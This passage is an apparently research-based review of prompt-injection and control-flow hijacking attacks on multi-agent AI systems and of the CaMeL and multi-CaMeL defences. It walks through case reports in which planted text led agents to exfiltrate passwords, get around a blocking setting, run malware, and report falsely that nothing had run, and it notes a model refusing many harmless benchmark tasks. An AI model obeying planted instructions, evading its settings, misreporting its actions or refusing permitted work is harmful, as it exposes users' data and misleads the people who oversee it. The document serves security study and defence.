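PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for AI products, demonstrated attacks much closer to the original definition of control-flow hijacking. One targeted Antigravity, Google's programming tool. In *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a user asks Gemini to follow an online guide for connecting two pieces of software. Text hidden in the guide makes Gemini collect passwords and code from the user's project, put them into a web address and start a browser sub-agent to open it. The attacker then reads the data from a log of visits to that address.

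The user had asked for programming help and had given no reason to send data out. The researchers used Antigravity's recommended settings, under which Gemini decides when to ask for human approval. The attack also required the browser feature to be on. Google's default list of sites that the browser could visit included a public service for recording visits, which the attack used. Another default setting should have kept Gemini from reading the passwords, but Gemini got around it with the same persistence that makes agents useful when they meet a genuine obstacle.

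This attack depended less on relayed reports than the false-error attack does. Gemini, the main agent, read the hostile guide itself and followed the instructions, so it was not resistant to injection. The sub-agent made it possible to send the data.

In PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, text planted in an open-source project led Snowflake's coding agent to run an attacker's program without the user's approval. The attack worked in about half of attempts. Snowflake released a fix on 28 February 2026, just over three weeks after receiving the report.

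In one run, a sub-agent started a second sub-agent, which ran the program. By the time the reports reached the main agent, they no longer mentioned that the program had run. The main agent told the Snowflake user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it. The warning wrongly implied that the command had not yet run, so a user who believed it would have had no reason to disconnect the computer or change passwords. This is the reverse of a failure in the Cornell Tech logs, where an agent recognised the danger but reported success.

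### Product tests and laboratory tests

Tests of products can reveal weaknesses that come from a company's own choices. Google's list of permitted sites and the missing approval step in Snowflake's agent would not appear in a system that researchers built themselves. Product tests can also show the effect of safeguards. In the Unit 42 test, the application was vulnerable until the researchers changed a setting, which made it resistant to those attacks. A success rate from an open-source framework without such a setting would have been a poor guide to the risk for the application's users.

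Shipped products are harder to study than laboratory systems. Codex does not expose its sub-agents' messages, so Wang and Mannby could examine the lost warnings only in Claude Code and their own harness. They could not rewrite the instructions that either product gave its sub-agents. Products also change quickly, so a published test may describe a default that no longer exists. Explore, for example, has moved away from Haiku. In a laboratory system, researchers can replace one model, keep everything else fixed and inspect every message, so the reference harness provides some of the best evidence on what caused the errors in the shipped products.

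None of these tests measured how often the main agent in a current product runs hostile code because of text a sub-agent read. Triedman and colleagues counted executions of hostile code, but with 2024 models in open-source frameworks. Wang and Mannby used current products with their own sub-agents, but counted wrong answers. The Snowflake attack combined a shipped product, sub-agents and code execution, but PromptArmor does not make clear whether the second sub-agent read the planted text itself or only received a command from the first. A more decisive test would put a false error message in a file, have a sub-agent in Claude Code or Codex read it, keep the main agent's usual tools and permission checks in place, and count how often the main agent ran the file.

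## Case reports and measurements from the field

Evidence from outside planned tests includes demonstrations, in which researchers attack a system they set up themselves, and disclosed flaws, which are weaknesses in a product or live system that researchers report to its owner. It also includes actual attacks, in which someone targets a system without its owner's consent. None of the main cases from 2025 and 2026 is a known attack that made one agent misuse another.

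| Case | Published | Kind of evidence | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow's Now Assist | November 2025 | Demonstration | Several |
| Claude for Chrome | July 2026 | Disclosed flaw | One |
| Google's ADK repository | August 2026 | Disclosed flaw, demonstrated on a copy | Several |
| MCP servers at Google, JPMorgan and others | October 2026 | Disclosed flaws | One |
| Spread from MCP to A2A | May to October 2026 | Described attack path | Several |

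### Google's Agent Development Kit repository

The best-documented case involves the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the toolkit Trail of Bits used in its demonstrations. In *I'll Just Call You* (2026), Dan Lisichkin of the AI security company Pillar Security described how an outsider could use one of the repository's agents to start another with more authority.

A triage agent ran whenever anyone opened a pull request (a proposed code change). It could read, label and comment on the request. A second agent, built on Gemini, ran only when a trusted person mentioned it at the start of a comment, and it took the rest of the comment as its instructions. It held a credential for editing issues (problem reports) and pull requests but could not add code to the repository.

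The triage agent posted its comments through adk-bot, a user account with trusted collaborator status. The software checked which account had posted a comment, but not where the text came from. A stranger could therefore start the Gemini agent by opening a pull request with text that made the triage agent mention it. The account's status accidentally created a handoff between the two agents that Google's developers had not set up.

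Lisichkin tested the attack on a copy of the setup. The triage agent ignored the first planted texts because it had instructions to apply the project's contribution guidelines. Lisichkin then presented the comment as a step the guidelines required, and the agent posted it. The Gemini agent started and listed its tools. Because a setting was missing, it also had access to the command line, which an attacker could use to steal its credential.

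The credential did not allow an attacker to merge code, so Lisichkin devised a way to trick a maintainer into merging it. The attacker first submits a pull request containing harmful code and waits for a maintainer to look at it. A second pull request then hijacks the agents, which rewrite the maintainer's comment, post a favourable review of the harmful code and change its labels. A maintainer who trusted this false history might merge the code. Google paid no reward because the attack still depended on deceiving a person, but tightened the repository's security.

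Within days of the discovery, Google added another pair of agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues that anyone could submit, and the other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account asked. The analysis agent also posted as adk-bot, a trusted account, so it could start the code-writing agent. A filter restricted that agent to Git and GitHub commands, but Git can start other programs. An outsider who opened an issue could have run any command and stolen adk-bot's access token and two Google keys.

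Lisichkin could not determine whether the token allowed someone to add code directly. Google replied that an attacker's code would still have had to pass the company's internal import and review process before entering its codebase. Google removed the affected workflows by 2 July and confirmed the fix on 21 July.

Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable configuration was live, but the demonstration of the first route ran on a copy of the repository. Another researcher had shown that part of that route worked on the real repository by making the triage agent post a harmless marker. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts, but describes none that started the second agent.

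The case shows that agents can be connected through an ordinary website, a connection that a developer who mapped only the handoffs inside an agent framework would have missed. It does not show that resistant agents can form a vulnerable team, because the triage agent obeyed the planted text. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Агент против агента»*, Pillar's researchers believe that a separate bot account for the triage agent could have prevented most of the attack.

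### The ServiceNow case

Nine months earlier, in November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar demonstration, which showed that agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a product for handling business requests, could recruit one another on an attacker's behalf. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the problem, and AppOmni published the details.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and summarised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. A low-privilege user then filed a ticket with planted text in its description, and the administrator had the first agent work on it. The text presented copying a different, confidential ticket into this one as a required step. It also suggested finding other agents for anything the first agent could not do.

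ServiceNow's orchestrator found the record-management agent, which copied the confidential text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. Now Assist agents normally act with the privileges of the person who started the conversation, so the system's access rules allowed every step. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give an attacker administrator rights and to email out the contents of records.

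Costello's attack closely resembles OMNI-LEAK, which suggests that the vulnerable design in that laboratory study was realistic. It also required less knowledge of the system, because the planted text left the orchestrator to find a suitable agent.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. By default, agents published to the same channel joined one team and could discover each other. The attack also needed tools that ran without human approval, so the discovery settings alone did not make a system vulnerable. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different jobs on separate teams.

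Lisichkin's claim to have found the first case in production is defensible only if "production" means a configuration that an organisation is actually using, which is where Lisichkin found the flaw. Costello attacked a commercial product in a test setup.

### Instructions that cross protocols

In October 2026, press reports described malicious instructions spreading between agents through two common protocols. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and data sources, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which Google developed, to delegate work to other agents.

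The reports concerned work by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also publishes as Syed. Antipov (2026) wrote in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that Syed had shown chains in which an injected instruction passed from one component to the next as an ordinary command. A French report, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, also called the work a demonstration.

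*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a narrower problem than control-flow hijacking. Some MCP servers fetched any address an agent gave them without checking where it led, so anyone who could influence the agent could make the server contact systems on its private network. The server is another confused deputy, and the attacker needs to mislead only one agent.

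Syed reported flaws of this type to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, all of which fixed them. In its advisory, Google rated its flaw 8.0 out of 10 for severity and credited Syed. Most details of the other cases come from Syed's own account.

Syed had argued in May that the problem was structural, so teams that shared no code would make the same mistake. The JPMorgan case supports this. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so the bank must have introduced the flaw itself. However, five examples from someone who was looking for the flaw are not enough to estimate what share of servers have it.

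The evidence for spread between agents is weaker. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May, gives three scenarios for moving an attack from one protocol to another (*Protocol Pivoting* (2026)). A June document, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), sets out one path:

1. An agent that uses MCP reads content with a planted instruction.
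2. The instruction makes the agent call an MCP tool that reaches an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task over A2A, and the receiving agent extends to it the trust it has in the sender.
4. The receiving agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

Step 3, laundering across a protocol boundary, is plausible given the laboratory results, but Syed presented the path as a subject for further analysis. The October fixes confirm that step 2 was possible on real servers, but not that a second agent accepted the instruction.

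MCP also carries tool descriptions, which are metadata that an attacker can change. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs. A malicious server posed as a trivia tool, then changed its description so that the agent misused a legitimate WhatsApp tool and sent the user's messages to an attacker. The demonstration needed only one agent, and the user had already approved the tool that sent the messages.

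### The July disclosures

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, described four attacks that separate teams published within about ten days in July. Adversa AI lists the attacks' subjects as Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT's connectors to other services, poisoned memory and browser extensions. None of these inherently involves a second agent.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that another installed extension could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, without any prompt injection. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

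Constantin sees the same weakness in all four attacks. The Claude flaw resembles the ADK case in that both systems accepted a trigger without establishing who was behind it. But it gives no evidence about orchestrators or reports from sub-agents, so it should not be counted as a control-flow hijack of a multi-agent system.

### Planted instructions on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examines how often people plant the text needed to hijack a system through a web page. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 suspicious phrases, then used grouping and manual review to exclude tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches.

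The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The paper's larger total of 15,387 includes instructions found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers searched those services directly for suspicious phrases, so the extra cases can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are.

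Most of the instructions had little to do with hijacking. The table covers all 15,387, and some count under more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade an AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 |
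| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 |
| Extract secrets or system instructions | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive texts told a model to produce nonsense. Only 157 tried to make it issue a harmful command, such as one to delete a database. These and the 13 attempts to extract information make up about 1% of the total. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions on their own sites, often to deter automated data collection. Only 220 instructions were in user contributions such as forum comments, which matter most for an attacker without a website.

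These counts are a lower bound. The search missed images, disguised wording and most text in other languages. It would also have missed false error messages and forged records that contained none of the listed phrases, and those kinds of text worked best against several multi-agent systems. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's task directly, but this is partly because many of the phrases they searched for are used by attackers to override a task.

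The researchers also gave 13 models 100 of the texts, each in four page formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes clues that the instruction was hidden. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as malicious and followed it anyway. The models had no tools to misuse, so the results do not measure how often a planted text would change an agent's actions. Agents also do not visit pages at random, so multiplying these rates by the share of affected pages would not give a hijacking rate.

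Planted instructions may be growing more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study that found a 32% increase in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point measured prompts rather than pages, and its figure depends on which customers it monitors and how often its detector raises false alarms.

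### Why case reports cannot give a rate

A case report can establish that an attack path existed in a system in use, and which permissions made it possible. Calculating a rate also requires the number of systems researchers found secure and the number of attacks that failed. Researchers seldom publish either number. For instance, Lisichkin mentions that the triage agent ignored early attempts but doesn't say how many.

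Some demonstrations deliberately don't test whether an injection would succeed. Pillar Security's *My Agentic Trust Issues* (2026) describes an earlier single-agent flaw in Google's workflows. The researchers relaxed the standing instructions in their copy of the agent to show what an attacker could do after a successful injection. This was a reasonable way to test the agent's permissions, but it doesn't show how often the original agent would have obeyed the injected instructions.

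Commercial incentives also influence what becomes public. A security company has more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one, and a company that suffers an attack has reason to keep quiet. AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect ServiceNow's agents on 19 November, the same month the press covered Costello's findings. ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, so the finding does not depend on AppOmni alone.

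Public lists of incidents inherit these biases and can also inflate counts of attacks by including researchers' demonstrations. The ADK case was a researcher's demonstration, but it has an entry in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation (OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026)).

Actual hijacks may also go unrecognised. In Google's repository, a comment from adk-bot would have looked like a trusted collaborator's, whether the agent had composed it or copied it from a stranger. In ServiceNow, the agents acted with the administrator's privileges, and the agent that changed the record was not the one that had read the planted text. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. That could reveal that something went wrong, but an investigator would also need the messages between the agents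 to find out which one was misled, and products such as Codex do not expose those messages.

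## Why securing each agent does not secure the system

In most of the attacks described so far, at least one agent obeyed the planted text. A developer might respond by building each agent so that text it reads cannot add to the actions it takes, as CaMeL does for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues concluded from an experiment and a proof that giving every agent this protection does not protect the team as a whole.

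### Control-flow integrity in ordinary software

CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, an idea that comes from an older problem in software security. C and C++ programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker overwrite part of it. The overwritten values may determine what the program does next. For instance, when a function finishes, the computer reads a stored address to find where to continue. An attacker who changes that address can send the program somewhere else. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016) calls this control-flow hijacking.

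In *A Theory of Secure Control-Flow* (2005), Abadi, Budiu and colleagues defined control-flow integrity as the property that a program follows "only certain paths, in accordance with a static policy". In most implementations, an analysis draws a graph of all the program's legitimate jumps before it runs. During execution, a check compares each jump against this graph if an attacker could have altered it. The attacker can still corrupt memory, but can send the program to far fewer places.

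The graph usually allows more destinations than it should. If a program calls one function at one point and a similar function at another, a simple analysis may allow either function at both points, even though the source code makes clear which belongs where. According to Burow and colleagues, existing methods are all reported to remove more than 99% of possible destinations, but those that remain are often enough for an attack.

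For AI agents, the steps that matter are tool calls, including calls to other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the results the tools return. An agent or a team has control-flow integrity if it stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Ordinary software uses the same control-flow graph for every run, but in an agent system a model writes a new plan for each request.

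### How CaMeL protects one agent

CaMeL separates a planning model from a quarantined model that handles untrusted data, following a pattern that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023). CaMeL's plan is a Python program, which a custom interpreter executes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the summary to the colleague's address. The planning model refers to the notes and the summary only by variable names. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to forward them elsewhere, it may cause the quarantined model to write a bad summary. But the program still contains only one email call, to the address the user supplied.

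The interpreter also tracks the provenance of each value, including the other values it depends on. A developer can write security policies that use these records, and the interpreter checks the policies at each tool call. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to see it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that such policies are needed because control-flow integrity alone fixes which calls run but does not protect the values passed to them. If the user had asked for the summary to go to whoever chaired the meeting, an attacker who edited the notes could change the recipient without adding a call.

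The policies reduce the number of harmless tasks a system completes in practice. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning the policies on reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 67% to 38% with GPT-5.2, and from 71% to 38% with MiMo-v2.5. These estimates are rough because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

The policies added little security on these tasks. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without them and in none of 588 with them. Garby and colleagues judged that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so separating the two models would normally be enough to stop it.

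Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies in all their experiments because any particular set would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore concern only control-flow integrity.

### Whose plan changes

Their counterexample is the theft of the job applicants' data described earlier. Each of the three agents used GPT-5.2 as both its planning model and its quarantined model. Comparing the programs the planning models wrote with and without the planted instruction shows where the protection failed.

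| Agent | Program without the attack | Program with the attack | How the planted text reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Get the records, have them summarised, tell the notification agent to send the summary to Julie | The same | As returned data |
| Database agent | Run one query for the applicants' records | The same | As returned data |
| Notification agent | Send Julie a Slack message | Send Julie a Slack message and email an outsider | As part of its instruction |

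Only the notification agent's plan changed, although this agent never accessed the database. Its planning model treated the orchestrator's sentence as its user's instruction, which is how CaMeL is designed to work. Each agent followed its own plan and so had control-flow integrity, but the system as a whole did not, because the extra email originated in the database rather than in the real user's request.

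Provenance tracking did not prevent the theft. The orchestrator's interpreter could trace the summary to the database, but no rule stopped the program from putting the summary into an instruction, and the instruction did not include the provenance record. A policy in the notification agent that allowed only addresses supplied by the user would probably have failed too, because the outsider's address appeared to that agent to come from the user. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped this email, because it does not depend on where an address appears to come from.

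One success is enough for a counterexample, and Peters-Gill and colleagues do not say how often the attack works.

### An attack that individual protection stops

Securing each agent separately does stop some attacks on multi-agent systems. The OMNI-LEAK attack works only if the database agent adds a query to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it five times against GPT-5.2 agents protected by CaMeL, and it failed every time. The agents still answered every harmless question correctly.

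Five trials are weak evidence by themselves, and the explanation of why the attack should fail is more convincing. Attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the most vulnerable model in the original experiments, succeeded about once in six queries. At that rate, five attempts would all fail about 40% of the time without any protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report no result for GPT-5.2 without CaMeL.

That explanation depends on what the user asks. To answer Naik and colleagues' question about Mark's department, the orchestrator needs to call the database agent only once and does not need to put any of the reply into another agent's instruction. If the user also asks who else works in that department, the orchestrator might look up Mark's department and insert the answer into a second question to the same agent. Because the attacker's text is in the department field, the database agent would then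 receive it as an instruction and could write a query for the social security numbers. Neither study reports testing such a question, but Peters-Gill and colleagues' proof covers this pattern.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to systems in which agents call other agents as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues write such a system as

*M* = (*A*, *H*, *T*)

where *A* is the set of agents, *T* is the set of tools, and *H* is a tree with an arrow from each agent to the agents it can call. The user talks only to the agent at the top. Every other agent has exactly one parent, treats that parent as its user, and returns its answer as a tool would.

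The theorem states that if a system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity, even if each of its agents has control-flow integrity.

The proof relies on an expressivity assumption, which requires the agents to be reasonably flexible. It has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
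- For any agent and any two of its tools, some request makes the agent call one and then call the other with input that depends on the first result. The agents it can call count as tools, and the two tools may be the same one used twice.

An agent whose tool returns untrusted data, such as one that reads web pages, must have a parent or a child, because the system is a tree with more than one agent.

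**If the web agent has a child**, some request makes it read a page and then give the child an instruction that depends on the page. The child's planning model treats the instruction as trusted, so the child's plan depends on untrusted data.

If a web agent has a parent agent, the parent can ask it to read a page and return the contents. Some requests lead the parent to give the web agent a second instruction that depends on those contents. On that second call, the web agent's own plan depends on untrusted data.

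The proof calls the same agent twice because the parent might have no other child. The question about Mark and his department follows this pattern. In the job-applicant attack, the orchestrator had a second child and passed the data to that one instead.

The theorem proves that at least one user request is vulnerable. This rules out a security guarantee for the whole team, but it does not establish how large the risk is. A team could handle thousands of requests without a tool's output ever entering another agent's instruction. Even when it does, the planning model may ignore the planted text.

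The assumption is also slightly too weak for the proof as written, because an instruction can "depend" on a web page merely when the program uses the page to choose between two instructions that the planning model wrote in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept such a choice as compatible with control-flow integrity. The proof works only if some request makes an agent copy returned text into an instruction. The job-applicant request did this and was quite ordinary, so the stronger assumption is still reasonable.

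### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, changes how one agent calls another. Each call has a message, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of named variables, whose contents that model cannot see. The planning model writes a program that can fetch the variables and pass them to tools or to the quarantined model. In the job-applicant example, the notification agent would receive a message to send the attached summary to Julie and a variable containing the summary. At worst, the planted instruction would appear in the Slack message to Julie.

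The agents' prompts tell them to use the variables for anything that came from a tool, but the protection does not rely on their compliance, because the interpreter does not let any message depend on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps each variable's provenance attached as the variable moves between agents, so a developer could apply one set of security policies to the whole team.

The rule on messages is enough to give the team control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so every message in that plan is trusted. The plans of the agents that receive those messages are then trusted too, and so on down the tree. The theorem no longer applies, because a parent can't put a tool's output into a child's instructions.

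In one task from the experiments, the user asks the team to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send them feedback. With ordinary CaMeL in each agent, an orchestrator running Gemini 2.5 Pro pasted the text of Dora's page into its instruction to the Slack agent. The page contained a planted instruction, and the Slack agent sent a malicious link to a third person before messaging Dora. With multi-CaMeL, a different planted instruction on the same sites had no effect.

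The attack failed under multi-CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed. However, the program in their appendix shows that the planning model wrote the feedback before any agent had opened the websites. The feedback praised the websites' design and content, and Dora and Eve received it unchanged.

### Attack success rates on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the protection more broadly, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo's four sets of tasks. They divided each set's tools among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. The office tools, for example, went to separate agents for email, calendar and files. Dividing the tools evidently did not make the tasks much harder. Judging by the individual results, the models completed an average of about 68% of harmless tasks on both benchmarks (the paper's printed averages of 71.0% and 71.7% do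 not match these results).

The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, which combine into 949 attacked tasks. The researchers ran all 949 for each model under three setups.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
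| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Putting CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the successful attacks. The remaining rates correspond to about nine successes in 4,745 runs. All of these involved laundering between agents, which multi-CaMeL prevents by design, and no attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference for either affected model alone could be.

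The average of 0.2% may understate the risk of laundering, because the attack texts came from a benchmark for single agents and many of the tasks never require one agent to pass outside text to another. An attacker who knew that every agent had CaMeL would choose a request that requires this, such as the one about job applicants, and write the planted text to survive a summary.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.0% without any protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones. They point to the public competition in which participants adapted their attacks and eventually broke every model tested.

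The average of 12.9% also depends heavily on the choice of models, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for almost all successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 28% of the harmless tasks, so its low rate may be due more to an inability to carry out many of the attacks than to caution.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how often the protected teams finished harmless tasks. Besides MultiAgentDojo, they used AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 of its 141 tasks because the required data did not exist. Each cell gives the figures for no CaMeL, CaMeL in each agent and multi-CaMeL, in that order.

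| Model | AssetOpsBench tasks completed (%) | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4, 67.0, 67.9 | 69.1, 53.6, 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5, 82.1, 79.5 | 86.6, 73.2, 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2, 64.3, 48.2 | 78.4, 38.1, 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9, 55.4, 50.9 | 76.3, 42.3, 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3, 20.5, 26.8 | 27.8, 13.4, 7.2 |

On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered them by another 3.2. The researchers call this further drop modest and note that the confidence intervals overlap for every model, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. GPT-4.1's score fell 16 points between individual CaMeL and multi-CaMeL, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 2 of 100 comparisons. On MultiAgentDojo, the further drop from multi-CaMeL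 averaged nearly 9 points.

A developer choosing whether to adopt multi-CaMeL would care more about the total performance loss than about this last step. On AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Fable 5 lost about 20. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 failed more than two-thirds of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models improve, and the results broadly support this, though Fable 5's result on AssetOpsBench is an exception.

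Fable 5's results on MultiAgentDojo are hard to interpret because it often refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. The researchers counted refusals on 52 of the 97 tasks. They suspect the model associated the benchmark with prompt injection, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary use. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of it.

The 52 cannot all be outright refusals in the unprotected setup, because Fable 5 completed 67 of the 97 tasks there. The count may include any task that the model refused in at least one setup. If CaMeL's design provoked some refusals, excluding those tasks understates how many tasks fail because of CaMeL. Frequent refusals may also have lowered Fable 5's attack success rate, since an agent that refuses the user's task is unlikely to reach the planted text.

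Most of the other failures came from writing the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool if it turns out to need one, but a CaMeL agent can make only the calls in its plan. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions.

In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period. The orchestrator's program was already written, and it used the substitute data without detecting the substitution. Hiding sub-agents' reports from the planning model prevents an attacker from steering it with a false error, but it also prevents the model from responding to real errors.

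### Steering between planned branches

Multi-CaMeL still allows untrusted data to decide which planned branch runs. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that exploit this. They studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent needs a plan for many possible screens, and the plans in their study averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

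In one of their attacks, an advertisement on a web page imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for dismissing such notices. The quarantined model misidentifies the advertisement as one, the program clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. The attacker has not added a step to the plan, so control-flow integrity holds.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 attacks of this kind on a version of CaMeL for computer use that had no security policies. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent, so control-flow integrity gave almost no protection against them. Adding limits on which sites and values each branch could use reduced the rate to zero. The researchers designed the attacks to work within the plan and tested them on single agents, so the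 figures do not show how often branch steering would work against a team.

Branch steering could bring back a weaker form of the false-error attack. Suppose a planning model includes a fallback in case FileSurfer cannot open a document. A false error achieves little if the fallback is to tell the user, but if it is to have ComputerTerminal run the file, the attacker gets the same result as before without the system leaving its plan. A planning model that anticipates more obstacles will produce a more capable team, but it also gives an attacker more branches to choose from. Overly permissive graphs cause a similar problem in ordinary software.

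In an extreme case, the plan can permit almost anything. One of the banking tasks Garby and colleagues ran required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file specified. Without security policies, an attacker could then direct the agent by altering the file, while the agent technically kept to its plan.

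Garby and colleagues propose a stricter property, a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted input must not change anything the system labels as trusted, except whether the program finishes. This property rules out branch steering for trusted actions, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL does not satisfy it. But many useful requests require an action to depend on outside data. Garby and colleagues' agent handles these requests by letting the planning model mark selected data as trusted in advance.

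Only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded against that agent, both on a task in which the user told it to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Provenance could not distinguish the attacker's request from the original, because the user had asked the agent to trust whatever the file contained.

Control-flow integrity also doesn't protect against false information that leaves the sequence of tool calls unchanged. The forged records that misled Claude Code and Codex required no extra tool calls, so a multi-agent system using multi-CaMeL could still pass on the same wrong answers.

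### Missed dependencies and other kinds of team

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the interpreter detects every case where a message depends on a tool's output. Garby and colleagues found that the CaMeL interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends, sometimes misses a dependency. For example, a program might record a customer as rich, then change the record to "not rich" unless the customer's balance exceeds some amount. CaMeL updates a value's provenance only when the program changes the value. If the balance is high, the record doesn't change, so it still counts as public even though it reveals that the balance exceeds that amount.

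Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw and that their software may therefore sometimes fail to enforce the rule on messages. The practical danger is probably small, because the flaw reveals or alters a choice already in the program rather than copying an attacker's text into an instruction.

Garby and colleagues mention another flaw only in a footnote, but it could matter more. When a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. The orchestrator did this when it put the applicants' summary into a sentence for the notification agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not discuss the flaw. If their interpreter inherited it, the rule on messages would fail in the case it was meant for. No attack succeeded, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since the prompts also told the agents to put untrusted data in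 variables.

CaMeL also leaks information when it retries failed programs, because it does not track what each failure reveals. If a policy blocks an action only when a secret has a certain value, each failure discloses a little about the secret, and repeated attempts could disclose all of it. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it does not retry failed programs.

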